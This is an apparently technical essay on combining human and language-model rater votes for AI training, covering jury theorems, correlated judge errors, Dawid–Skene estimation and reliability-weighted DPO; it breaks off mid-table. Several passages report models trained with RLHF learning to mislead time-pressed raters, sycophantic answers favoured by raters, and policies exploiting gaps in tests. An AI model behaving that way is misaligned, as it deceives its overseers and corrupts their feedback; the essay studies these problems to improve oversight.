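The theorem gives the chance of a correct result before anyone has voted. A developer who already has a 3–2 vote wants to know how likely it is that these three raters are right. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, derives the answer from Bayes's theorem. Suppose *h* raters choose answer A and *k* choose answer B. If A is correct, votes like these have probability $p^h(1-p)^k$. If B is correct, the probability is $(1-p)^h p^k$. Dividing one by the other gives the strength of the evidence, and multiplying by the odds before the vote gives the odds after it:

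$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{votes})}{P(B \mid \text{votes})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{h-k}$$

If the two answers were equally likely to be correct before the vote and each rater has a 70% chance of being right, each vote in the winning margin multiplies the odds that the majority is right by 2.33. The probability that the majority is right is 70% after a 3–2 vote, 93% after a 4–1 vote, and 99% after a 5–0 vote.

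The formula depends only on the margin. Each vote for A cancels one for B, because the two raters are equally competent and one of them must be wrong. A 51–50 vote and a 3–2 vote each leave one uncancelled vote, so each provides as much evidence as a single rater's opinion. List compares a 12–0 jury with one that splits 507–493. The second is almost evenly divided, but it provides stronger evidence because its margin is 14 rather than 12.

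List concludes that anyone who wants a demanding standard of proof should require a fixed lead rather than a fixed proportion such as two thirds. At a competence of 0.7, a developer who wants at least 90% confidence needs a lead of three votes. The developer can get this lead by asking raters one at a time and stopping once either answer is three votes ahead, which takes 6.4 votes on average.

The odds before the vote can matter as much as the vote. Suppose model A has been right in 80% of its past disagreements with model B, and raters now favour B's answer 3–2. If each rater is independently right 70% of the time, B's answer has only a 37% chance of being correct. A 4–1 vote would raise that to 76%. Condorcet's own version of the formula leaves out the prior odds, which amounts to assuming they are even.

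*A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence* (Romeijn and Atkinson, 2009) explains what is wrong with treating 51–50 and 3–2 votes as equally strong evidence. The formula that equates them assumes that the raters' competence is known. If 101 raters really had a competence of 0.7, the correct answer would typically win by about 40 votes, and a lead of one would be extremely unlikely. A 51–50 vote more naturally suggests that the raters find the question very hard, so the vote is evidence about their competence as well as about the answer.

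Romeijn and Atkinson treat every competence between 0.5 and 1 as equally likely before the vote. For *n* voters, the probability that the majority is right then equals the chance that *n* + 1 tosses of a fair coin give no more heads than the majority has votes. This is 42/64, or 66%, for a 3–2 vote and 54% for a 51–50 vote. They also compare a jury of ten that votes 10–0 with a jury of 100 that votes 56–44. Under the margin formula, the larger jury is more likely to be right because it has a lead of 12 votes rather than 10. In their model, the unanimous ten are right with 99.95% probability and the majority of 56 with 88%.

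The model still assumes that raters are independent and never less accurate than chance. So although it corrects the formula for close votes in large groups, it still gives a 5–0 majority a 98% chance of being right, almost as high as before.

### What independence requires

Raters who never see each other's votes can still vote in correlated ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, attributes this to common causes. People judge from the same evidence, with the same concepts and methods, and under the same conditions, such as noise or heat. If one person gets the answer right, the evidence was probably not misleading, so others are more likely to be right too, and one person's error likewise makes errors by others more likely.

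Raters of AI outputs share more influences than most juries do. They read the same two answers and the same instructions, often within the same time limit, and if they look something up, they may well use the same web page. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) summarises earlier proofs that a group that relies on a few imperfect sources cannot become more reliable than those sources, however large it is. If five raters all trust the same mistaken page, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one rater's judgment.

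A statistician can restore independence by holding the common causes fixed. Among questions with the same evidence, wording and web pages, knowing that one rater is right may not help predict whether another is. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that this puts the assumption of competence at risk, because someone who is right on 70% of all questions may be right on a much smaller share of those where the evidence is misleading. The description of the situation has to include the common causes for independence to be plausible, but has to leave most of them out for competence above one half to be plausible. They call this the fundamental tension between independence and competence.

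Raters might be right 80% of the time on five questions out of six, but only 20% of the time on the sixth, where most of them share a misconception. They are still right 70% of the time on average. They vote independently on any given question, but the developer cannot tell which kind of question it is. A panel of five is then right 79% of the time, compared with 84% if each rater had a 70% chance of being right on every question. The effect on lopsided votes is much larger. The table shows the probability that the majority is right under three assumptions, with even odds before the vote.

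| Vote | Competence known to be 0.7 | One question in six misleads | Competence unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 70% | 70% | 66% |
| 4–1 | 93% | 82% | 89% |
| 5–0 | 99% | 83% | 98% |
| 51–50 | 70% | 70% | 54% |

The second column cannot exceed 83%, whatever the vote. A unanimous panel of 1,000 would show only that the question was either easy or misleading, with a five-in-six chance that it was easy. Developers who treat unanimous votes as verified facts therefore risk accepting wrong answers to misleading questions.

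Dietrich and Spiekermann replace Condorcet's conditions with weaker ones that allow for misleading questions. A voter's chance of being right may fall below one half in some situations, provided that it is above one half by any given amount at least as often as it is below by that amount. Larger groups are then still more reliable than smaller ones, which the abstract of their earlier proof, *Epistemic democracy with defensible premises*, summarises as "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups". As a group grows, the probability that its majority is correct approaches the share of situations in which the evidence favours the truth, plus half the share in which it favours neither side.

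The same reasoning covers ratings on a scale. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, prove a version for the median, the middle score when the scores are in order. If raters score factual accuracy from 1 to 5, each needs a better-than-even chance of not scoring too high and a better-than-even chance of not scoring too low. Few raters need to give exactly the right score. Again, if raters only tend to meet those conditions, a larger panel is more accurate but can still be wrong, however large it is.

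Averages of numerical estimates can tolerate more bias than majority votes. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) compares the squared error of a crowd's average with that of a member chosen from it. The average is almost always better, even when everyone's estimates lean the same way, because averaging removes much of the random error. The paper also finds that the best person to add is the one whose estimates differ most from the others', even if that person is somewhat less skilled. A vote between two answers benefits less from aggregation, because when a shared bias puts most raters on the wrong side, the majority answer is wrong and can't be nearly right, as an average can.

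### Counting effective votes

The usual summary of correlated errors is the effective number of votes, which comes from survey sampling:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Here ρ is the average correlation between two raters' errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. In the example with one misleading question in six, ρ is 0.24, so five votes carry about as much information as 2.6 independent ones. This fits the panel's 79% accuracy, since three independent raters with a competence of 0.7 would reach 78%. As the panel grows, the effective number of votes approaches 1/ρ, or 4.2.

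The best measurements of correlated errors come from language models, which developers increasingly use as judges alongside people or instead of them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli took their most common label as the correct one. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. The models' majority vote was right on 72% of pairs, compared with about 94% in a simulation of independent judges with the same error rates, adjusted for the difficulty of each pair.

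The nine models agreed unanimously on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on roughly 0.02%. Choosing models from different developers barely helped, because the three most correlated pairs of models were each from different developers. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation.

Part of this correlation may come from the answer key. If several models apply a stricter definition of contradiction than the crowd, they will all be marked wrong on the same items. In about half of the cases where all nine models missed the crowd's label, they had predicted a contradiction. But the answer key can't explain all of the correlation, because errors were also correlated in Kohli's second kind of task, which used 1,000 pairs of outputs from RewardBench, a benchmark with fixed correct choices. The error correlation there was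 0.44, which made nine votes worth only two independent ones. The majority was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single model.

A panel can be useful even when most of its votes are redundant. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to judge product data for online shops, with an average error correlation of 0.36. By the same formula, they were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. Errors were more strongly correlated within a model family (0.53) than across families (0.34), so adding a new prompt for the same model helped less than adding a new model. Most votes were redundant in both studies, but the studies differ on whether a panel beats its best member, which depends on how far ahead that member is.

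Human raters appear to do better. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset, which implies error correlations of 0.08 to 0.16. A panel of five would then be worth between three and four votes, but this is probably too high. Kohli simulated the panels by drawing from the 100 labels recorded for each pair and treated the people as interchangeable, so the estimate includes correlation from difficult questions but none from groups of people who think alike. More importantly, Kohli defined the correct answer as whatever most of the 100 people chose, so a misconception shared by most of them would count as correct.

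### What misleads raters about correctness

Earlier experiments identified features of AI outputs that lead many raters to make the same error. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo asked crowdworkers to mark errors in outputs that varied in assertiveness. The crowdworkers noticed fewer factual errors than experts did when the writing was assertive. Every rater on a panel reads the same confident sentences, so adding raters doesn't remove the effect.

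Flattery can also sway raters. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues had people compare truthful corrections of common misconceptions with well-written answers that endorsed the misconceptions. People usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. In existing preference data, the researchers found that agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer raters had chosen.

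Raters seldom have much time to check answers. In the 2024 paper *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct. The questions were about long passages or asked for computer programs. RLHF made the models more convincing but no more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming questions.

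That result makes the jury theorem harder to apply, because competence depends on the system as well as the rater. A panel may pass a test on a model's early outputs but do worse on later ones, after training has favoured errors that the raters tend to miss. If the raters' competence on wrong but persuasive answers falls below one half, adding raters makes the majority less reliable on those answers.

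Giving each rater more time often improves accuracy more than adding raters. If a longer look raises each rater's chance of being right from 0.7 to 0.8, the majority of five independent raters is right 94% of the time. Without the extra time, a developer would need 15 independent raters to do as well, and if their errors were correlated, adding raters might never achieve that accuracy.

Asking raters how sure they are may not help much. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people judged online comments, some of which contained logical fallacies. The comments were labeled as coming from a human, an AI or both, or had no label. A fallacy affected people's ratings of a comment's logic much more than it affected their confidence. Without a label, people were less confident about fallacious comments, but most other differences in confidence were not statistically significant. The labels biased people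 more than they biased language models, so a source label can push a whole panel of raters in one direction.

When raters tend to favour longer answers, the reliability of a narrow majority can depend on which answer it chose. Suppose the longer and shorter answers are equally likely to be correct, and raters choose correctly 85% of the time when the longer one is correct but only 55% of the time when the shorter one is, for an average of 70%. If they vote 3–2 for the shorter answer, it has a 93% chance of being correct. If they vote 3–2 for the longer answer, it has only a 33% chance, so the minority is probably right. These raters would usually have favoured the longer answer by a wider margin if it were correct.

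List shows that when raters' competence depends on which option is correct, the strength of the evidence depends on the size of the panel as well as the margin. Presenting the two answers in random order removes a bias towards the first answer, but not a bias towards longer or more confident answers, because those qualities stay with the answer wherever it appears.

Raters don't always follow surface features. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), two people compared pairs of mathematical proofs on five dimensions, including conciseness. They independently reached the same clear verdict on a substantial share of pairs, sometimes against what simple statistics such as word counts would suggest. They also preferred one proof on some dimensions and the other on the rest, so a good impression on one dimension did not decide them all. The researchers picked these cases to illustrate patterns,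 so the cases show that people can judge content carefully, but not how often they do.

Few recent studies directly measure how often raters choose the more accurate of two AI answers. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), eight people who had the relevant background material each compared 12 pairs of conversations. They called 39 of the 96 comparisons a tie. In the other 57, they preferred the answer with the higher correctness score 41 times (72%, 95% confidence interval 59% to 82%).

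The 72% figure is an uncertain measure of the raters' competence because a language model produced the correctness scores, and some of the 16 disagreements may be the model's mistakes. The interval is also wide enough that a majority of five independent raters would be correct 67% of the time if their competence were at the bottom of it and 96% of the time if it were at the top. The calculation also leaves out the two in five comparisons on which people saw no difference, where a forced choice might have been little better than chance.

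### Checking in place of voting

A developer can measure competence more directly by using pairs with a known answer. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes two ways to build them. For long answers, the researchers took two similar responses from the same model and planted one to three wrong names, numbers or dates in one of them, without changing the style. For short answers, they took 400 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, and paired the best answer to each with an incorrect one. They built the pairs to test language models as judges, but human raters could take the same test. The results would show whether raters check details and on which misconceptions a majority is likely to be wrong.

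When the actual task has a known answer, raters should have it. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) gave its raters, who all had at least a bachelor's degree in a scientific or technical field, the reference answer to each problem. They put correctness first and could consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only to break a tie. They could also call a pair a tie or say that both answers were bad, so they didn't have to pick a winner. With the reference answer, a rater can see that the sieve of Eratosthenes is the wrong algorithm for finding a generator without knowing the mathematics.

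When a program can check an answer, raters don't need to vote on it. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model's score with the result of a check, typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so confident wording and flattery don't raise the score. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its reasoning model R1 largely this way in 2025. A program checked final answers to math problems against known solutions and ran code against test cases.

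A check should replace votes when it is more reliable than they are, even if it is imperfect. For example, if a set of tests passes every correct program and one incorrect program in ten, passing multiplies the odds that a program is correct by ten. If half of a model's programs are correct, 91% of those that pass the tests will be correct. In the example where one question in six misleads the raters, a unanimous vote multiplies even odds by at most five.

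That 91% can fall during training, because the policy earns the same reward for an incorrect program that passes as for a correct one. If the policy learns to exploit gaps in the tests and half of its incorrect programs pass, a pass only doubles the odds that a program is correct. The same problem arises when hurried raters judge persuasive answers, but a developer can add a missing test once someone notices the gap. Finding these gaps is a good use of human raters, who can read a sample of the outputs that passed and look for programs written only to satisfy the tests, or for correct final answers that follow from faulty reasoning.

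Checks on prose are usually partial. A rater or a program can open each source that an answer cites and see whether it supports the sentence that cites it. This can settle individual claims, but not whether the answer omits something important. A developer who asks raters about specific claims, or asks for written reasons, learns what to look up, and a reliable source should then outweigh the votes.

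Some factual questions have an answer that nobody can yet establish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the evidence available to a whole population may not settle the truth, in which case the majority can be wrong however many people vote. For example, two AI answers might give different diagnoses for a short list of symptoms that fits both. Expert raters can judge which diagnosis is more likely given the symptoms and whether either answer is honest about its uncertainty, but the diagnosis they agree on may still be wrong.

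When two answers pass every available check, raters can still compare qualities the checks don't cover. One correct proof may be clearer or more concise than another, and one working program may be easier to maintain. A developer could measure the effects of some of these differences, such as how long another programmer takes to fix a bug. Other differences are matters of reader preference, and the jury theorem doesn't apply to them.

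## Weighting raters by reliability and finding a correct minority

A minority of raters is sometimes right because its members know more than the others. If a developer knows how often each rater is right, it can give better raters more influence, and for independent raters there is an exact formula for how much. Suppose rater *i* is right with probability $p_i$. That rater's vote for answer A is $p_i/(1-p_i)$ times as likely if A is correct as if B is. Multiplying these ratios together, as in the formula for equal votes, and taking logarithms gives

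$$\log\frac{P(A \mid \text{votes})}{P(B \mid \text{votes})} = \log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} + \sum_i v_i \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

where $v_i$ is +1 for a vote for A and −1 for a vote for B. The reliability weight of each rater is therefore log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the log-odds of being right. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush in 1982, and Lloyd Shapley and Bernard Grofman in 1984, proved that no other way of counting independent votes picks the correct answer more often when the two answers start out equally likely.

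An expert who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and a rater who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. If five such raters all disagree with the expert, their weights add up to 2.03, and the expert still has a 54% chance of being right. A sixth rater brings the total to 2.43, and the expert's chance falls to 44%. A developer who used the percentages themselves as weights would let two of these raters outvote the expert, since 0.6 + 0.6 is more than 0.9.

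In a panel of this expert and six raters who are each right 60% of the time, an equal vote is right 79% of the time and the weighted vote 90.1%. Almost all of the improvement comes from following the expert, who alone is right 90% of the time.

A rater who performs at chance gets a weight of zero. One who is right 40% of the time gets −0.41, so their vote for A counts as evidence for B. The weight grows without limit as competence approaches 100%. A rater with ten correct answers out of ten would get an infinite weight if the developer used the raw score as the estimate of competence. Adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to the record lowers the estimate to 11 out of 12 and the weight to 2.4.

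### Estimating reliability from agreement

The formula needs each rater's competence, which a developer rarely knows. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published an algorithm that estimates the correct answers and the raters' error rates together, from the votes alone. The table shows a simplified version applied to five raters and six questions. This version gives each rater a single accuracy and treats both answers as equally likely at the start.

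| Question | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Rater 5 | Majority | Probability of majority's answer after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A | B | A (4–1) | 99% |
| 2 | B | B | B | A | B | B (4–1) | 96% |
| 3 | A | A | B | A | A | A (4–1) | 96% |
| 4 | B | B | A | B | A | B (3–2) | 96% |
| 5 | B | B | B | A | A | B (3–2) | 96% |
| 6 | A | A | B | B | B | B (3–2) | 14% |

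The algorithm starts with a guess, usually the majority's answer to each question, and scores the raters against it. Raters 1 and 2 match the guess on five questions out of six (83%), Raters 3 and 4 on four (67%), and Rater 5 on three (50%). The odds that a rater is right are therefore 5 to 1 for Raters 1 and 2, 2 to 1 for Raters 3 and 4, and 1 to 1 for Rater 5.

Next, the algorithm uses these odds to re-estimate the answers. On question 6, Raters 1 and 2 together give odds of 5 × 5 = 25 for answer A, while the other three give 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 for answer B. The combined odds are 25 to 4 in favour of A, so the algorithm now gives the minority's answer an 86% probability of being correct.

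The algorithm then scores the raters again, giving partial credit according to these probabilities. Raters 1 and 2 rise to 95%, Raters 3 and 4 fall to 52% and Rater 5 to 36%. With the new scores, the probability of A on question 6 is 99.8%. Further rounds push Raters 1 and 2 towards 100%, and the algorithm stops when the numbers no longer change.

Six questions are too few to justify that much certainty. Raters 1 and 2 got their scores largely by agreeing with each other, and two colleagues who shared a misconception could have got the same scores. The algorithm treats agreement as a sign of competence because it assumes that raters' errors are independent once the correct answer is fixed.

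The full algorithm gives rater *j* a table of probabilities in place of a single accuracy. The entry $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ is the chance that the rater gives verdict *k* when the truth is *t*, which can capture habits such as calling too many pairs a tie. If $y_{ij}$ is rater *j*'s verdict on question *i* and $\pi_t$ is how common truth *t* is overall, each round computes

$$\gamma_{it} = \frac{\pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{t'} \pi_{t'} \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t',\,y_{ij}}} \qquad\text{and then}\qquad C^{(j)}_{tk} = \frac{\sum_i \gamma_{it}\,\mathbb{1}[y_{ij}=k]}{\sum_i \gamma_{it}}$$

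where $\gamma_{it}$ is the probability that *t* is the truth for question *i*, and the sums run over the questions that the rater judged. It also resets $\pi_t$ to the average of these probabilities. No round makes the observed votes less probable, but the algorithm may settle on a solution that is only the best in its neighbourhood.

A little algebra explains how votes can reveal competence when nobody knows the answers. If two independent raters with competences $p_1$ and $p_2$ agree on a share $a_{12}$ of questions with two options, then

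$$2a_{12} - 1 = (2p_1 - 1)(2p_2 - 1)$$

With three raters, there are three such equations and three unknowns. Suppose Raters 1 and 2 agree 74% of the time, Raters 1 and 3 agree 66% of the time, and Raters 2 and 3 agree 62% of the time. Competences of 90%, 80% and 70% fit these figures exactly. So do 10%, 20% and 30%, because on a two-way question, raters who are usually wrong agree as often as raters who are usually right. Only an outside assumption can rule out the second solution. Starting from the majority's answers in effect assumes that most raters do better than chance.

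The algorithm can fail badly when that assumption is false. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, simulated three raters for a science quiz with four options per question. One rater was right 90% of the time and the other two only 10%. A language model trained on the answers from Dawid and Skene's algorithm scored 19.4%, worse than guessing, while a model trained on majority labels scored 43.0%.

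With better raters, Dawid and Skene's algorithm is usually worth using. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, simulated raters sorting shop products into categories and compared three ways of combining their votes. Weighting each rater by a running score, which rose or fell after each item according to the consensus, barely beat the majority vote. Dawid and Skene's algorithm recovered the correct labels markedly better, and a text classifier trained on its labels was also more accurate.

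### Test questions with known answers

Questions with known answers measure a rater's competence directly, but a precise measurement takes many questions. If a rater answers 14 of 20 test questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval for that rater's competence runs from 48% to 85%, and the corresponding weight from about −0.1 to 1.8. With 70 of 100 correct, the interval is 60% to 78%, and the weight lies between 0.4 and 1.3. Dawid and Skene's algorithm uses no votes on tests and estimates competence from every pair that several people judged, but its estimates are also imprecise for raters who judged only a few pairs.

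Unlike extra votes, test questions show whether raters who agree with each other are right, and so which of the two solutions is correct. A developer can combine the methods by fixing the known answers and letting the algorithm estimate the rest. If question 6 in the table had been a test question with the answer B, Raters 1 and 2 would have ended just under 80% instead of near 100%.

But the test has to resemble the real work. A rater who does well on questions about common misconceptions may judge long computer programs badly, and one who recognises the test questions may take more care over them than over the rest.

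### Training with reliability estimates

Huang and colleagues applied Dawid and Skene's algorithm to the helpfulness votes in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Their version allows three verdicts for each pair of responses: the first is better, the second is better, or they are tied. They assume that every pair has a hidden true preference, though they describe it as a statistical summary of the votes, not an objectively correct answer. Before training, they drop the pairs that the algorithm classifies as ties.

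The remaining pairs count for more or less in the DPO loss depending on how far the raters agree. For each pair, the researchers compute the share *P* of the reliability scores that lies behind each response, ignoring votes for a tie, and measure the disagreement as the entropy $H = -\sum P \log_2 P$. Entropy is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split. The pair's weight is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh\frac{1-H}{\lambda} + 1\right)$$

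where λ controls how sharply the weight rises with agreement. With λ = 1 and equally reliable raters, a 5–0 vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 vote 0.51. The weight never drops below one half, so a close vote always keeps more than half the influence of a unanimous one.

The experiments used two small language models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, trained with DPO and two variants of it (SimPO and IPO), and compared each with a version trained on equally weighted votes. The main measure was the win rate, or how often a judging model prefers a system's answers to a fixed opponent's. For Llama trained with DPO on MultiPref, the win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark rose from 43.7% to 46.6%.

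The reliability method did better in 32 of the 36 comparisons across models, datasets, training methods and measures, and 15 of those gains were statistically significant. Ten of the 15 involved SimPO, which did very badly on HelpSteer2 without it. The method raised the SimPO version of Llama from 6.1% to 26.1% on Arena-Hard, still below the 36.9% Llama scored before any of this training. But when Qwen was trained on MultiPref, its Arena-Hard score fell with the method, from 78.2% to 77.1% under DPO and from 81.3% to 80.9% under IPO.

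Much of the effect seems to come from dropping pairs. Equally weighted votes left 12% of pairs tied in each dataset, while the algorithm classified 29% of pairs in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2 as ties. When the researchers kept the entropy weights but chose the winners by equally weighted votes, the Arena-Hard score was 42.5%, below plain DPO. They also tried removing the pairs on which raters said they were least confident, which requires no estimate of reliability. That raised the score to 45.2%, about half the full method's gain.

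The results for HelpSteer2 raise a further doubt about whether the method works by finding good raters. The published data do not identify the raters, so Huang and colleagues treated everyone who filled a given position in the list of ratings as one person. They argue that these stand-ins differ systematically, with scores from 0.48 to 0.70. But a position may score low because it was filled mainly on difficult pairs. If the method helps even when a "rater" is a mixture of people, its benchmark gains are weak evidence that it has distinguished reliable people from unreliable ones.

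In MultiPref, where each rater has an identifier, the average score was 0.646. A few raters scored below 0.4, but the researchers found that most of them had judged very few pairs, so a developer who dismissed the lowest scorers would mostly dismiss newcomers.

REALM takes a different route and needs only one label per item. It learns the correct answers and each rater's expertise β while training the language model itself. If the model gives label *y* a probability of *P(y)* and there are *K* possible labels, the chance that the rater chooses *y* is

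$$\beta\, P(y) + \frac{1-\beta}{K}$$

so a rater with β = 0 guesses at random. Ghiasvand and colleagues tested it on crowd workers' labels for Wikipedia comments, using the 150 workers who agreed most with a reference answer and the 150 who agreed least. With a single label per comment, a model that learned to detect personal attacks reached 92.4% accuracy, compared with 84.7% for ordinary training. With all the labels, it reached 93.5%, ahead of Dawid and Skene's algorithm at 91.6% and majority labels at 84.9%. Choosing workers from the two extremes favours any method that separates good from bad. On a dataset of emotions labelled by 82 trained raters of similar quality, the differences were within 0.4 points either way.

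REALM has the most trouble telling random guessing from real uncertainty when there are only two options, the usual format for comparing AI outputs. Suppose a rater picks the first answer on 80% of similar questions. That could mean that the model should be certain and the rater has an expertise of 0.6, or that the rater is perfect and the model should be only 80% sure. More options help because random guesses spread evenly over the wrong answers, while real uncertainty tends to settle on the plausible ones.

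In a simulation with two options, a rater who was right 90% of the time received an estimated expertise of 0.28, which in REALM's formula means being right 64% of the time. The estimates still ranked the raters correctly, so they can identify the better raters, but a developer who used them in the log-odds formula would give the best rater far too little weight.

### What a higher win rate shows

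All the gains on preference data so far are win rates, and a method might raise them without recovering the right labels. Testing this requires data in which the researchers know which labels are wrong. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, took 19,852 comparisons and reversed between 10% and 30% of them at random. Their method assigns a reliability weight *w* to each comparison, so it doesn't need to know who the raters are. If the model being trained gives the recorded winner a probability *p* of being the better answer, the method sets the probability of the recorded label to

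$$w\,p + (1-w)(1-p)$$

A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, 0.5 makes the comparison uninformative, and 0 reverses it. Training alternates between fitting the model and adjusting the weights, which stay at exactly 1 unless the model's prediction contradicts the label clearly enough. The table gives win rates against a model trained with DPO on the original labels, so 50% means the reversals did no harm. PLC-DPO is a competing method, also from 2026, that mixes each label with its opposite.

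| Labels reversed | DPO | PLC-DPO | Reliability-weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 53.8% | 52.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 53.7% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 54.0% | 55.1% |

Both methods beat training on the original labels without finding most of the errors. Reliability-weighted DPO lowered the weight of only 30–31% of the reversed comparisons, along with 11–13% of the correct ones. PLC-DPO spread its corrections evenly across reversed and correct comparisons, yet its win rates were just as good. Both methods also improved on DPO when no comparisons were reversed, so they probably help for another reason, such as keeping the model from fitting any label too confidently.

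This experiment used a Skywork reward model as the judge, so a win means that the answer scored higher with that model. Huang and colleagues used language models as judges, and Zhang and colleagues found that such judges pick a winner about as readily when raters disagree as when they agree. A judge that scores longer answers higher would favor a method that systematically sided with raters who prefer length.

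Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on what anyone can learn from a single vote. Suppose a reversed label and a genuine one are equally likely, and the true gap between the two answers in the Bradley–Terry model is *d* points. Even someone who knew the gap exactly would misclassify the label with a probability of at least $1/(1+e^{|d|})$. This minimum is 27% for a gap of one point and 5% for a gap of three. An unexpected vote on a close pair may be a slip or an honest minority opinion, and we can't tell which from that vote alone.

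Reversals are much easier to find when nearly everyone would agree on the better answer. In a simulation where all the errors fell on pairs with a gap of at least 3.5 points, Luo and colleagues found 95% of the errors while wrongly suspecting 0.8% of the correct labels. To find out whether a method recovers correct answers, a developer should therefore test it on pairs with known answers that the method has not seen.

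### Answers that are more popular than people expect

Reliability estimates depend on many votes from the same people. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a rule that can find a correct minority from one question. Each person answers the question and predicts how others will answer. The rule then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, meaning the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

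The main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because they know it as a large historic city, and they expect almost everyone to agree. The minority who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no and expect to be outvoted. The average prediction for yes is therefore higher than the actual share of yes votes, and the rule selects no. When the question is whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, the majority correctly says yes. The share of yes votes is higher than predicted, so the rule keeps the majority's answer.

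Weighting votes by confidence doesn't solve the Philadelphia question, because the two sides were about equally confident. Prelec and colleagues also construct two questions with identical votes and confidence but different correct answers, so no rule that uses only votes and confidence can get both right.

The rule works because people have some idea of how others would vote if each answer were true. Suppose 60% of people would say "yes" if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% would if it were. Everyone knows these two figures and initially considers both situations equally likely. By Bayes's theorem, someone who leans towards "yes" predicts that 78% will say "yes", while someone who leans towards "no" predicts 66%. The average prediction is 73%, but only 60% actually say "yes", so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer.

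The proof assumes that the group is very large, that its members reason in this way from shared background knowledge, and that each answer gets more votes when it is true than when it is false. It guarantees only the answer best supported by the evidence people have, which will be wrong if that evidence misleads everyone.

The rule is less accurate with small panels but still useful. In the example, five raters who all reason perfectly would be right 66% of the time when Philadelphia is not the capital, compared with 32% for a majority vote. If Philadelphia were the capital, the rule would be right 92% of the time and the majority 99%. A developer who uses the rule gains accuracy on misleading questions and loses a little on easy ones, so the benefit depends on how often questions mislead. Real raters also make errors in their predictions, which reduces the benefit further.

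In experiments with 490 questions, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for state capitals, where every statement named the state's largest city, which leads to the kind of error that the rule corrects best. It was 14% for general knowledge, although the researchers had chosen those questions so that the majority in a pilot test was wrong about half the time. They also asked dermatologists to judge whether skin lesions were malignant, and art professionals to estimate the prices of paintings. For a work worth $100,000, a typical professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority of professionals did so only 10% of the time. They all knew that expensive works are rare, so majority voting counted this shared knowledge once for each voter. The rule classified a work as expensive once about 25% of the professionals did.

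In *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, McCoy and Prelec (2017) turn the rule into a full statistical model that gives a probability for each answer instead of a single winner and allows for noisy predictions. When the same people answer several questions, the model also estimates their expertise. Dawid and Skene's algorithm in effect assumes that the consensus is usually right, but this model does not. McCoy and Prelec report that it performed well against other models on data from seven studies.

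These studies used between 12 and 51 people per question, and none of them involved AI outputs, so their error reductions may not hold for panels of three or five raters. The rule does suit disputed outputs that are wrong but plausible. A rater who knows that the sieve of Eratosthenes can't find a generator of a group may also realise that an answer using it will look plausible to others, and predict being outvoted. A developer could collect such predictions by asking one extra question per pair.

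The rule also selects a winner when no answer is correct, as when people report what they would do themselves. McCoy and Prelec describe a study in which about half of the students said they would walk around campus wearing a sign that read "Repent". Those who would wear it predicted that 61% of others would too, and those who wouldn't predicted 30%. The average prediction was about 46%, so "I would wear it" was surprisingly popular.

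### When the minority has different values

Every method in this section that estimates reliability assumes that each pair has one correct choice, so a dissenting rater looks like someone who makes mistakes. Suppose that 70% of raters always prefer short answers and 30% always prefer long ones. Each pair offers a short and a long answer of equal quality, and three randomly chosen raters vote on it. The table compares the results of majority voting and Dawid and Skene's algorithm on the same votes.

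| Votes for the short answer | Share of pairs | Winner by majority | Winner after three rounds of the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 34.3% | Short | Short |
| 2 of 3 | 44.1% | Short | Short |
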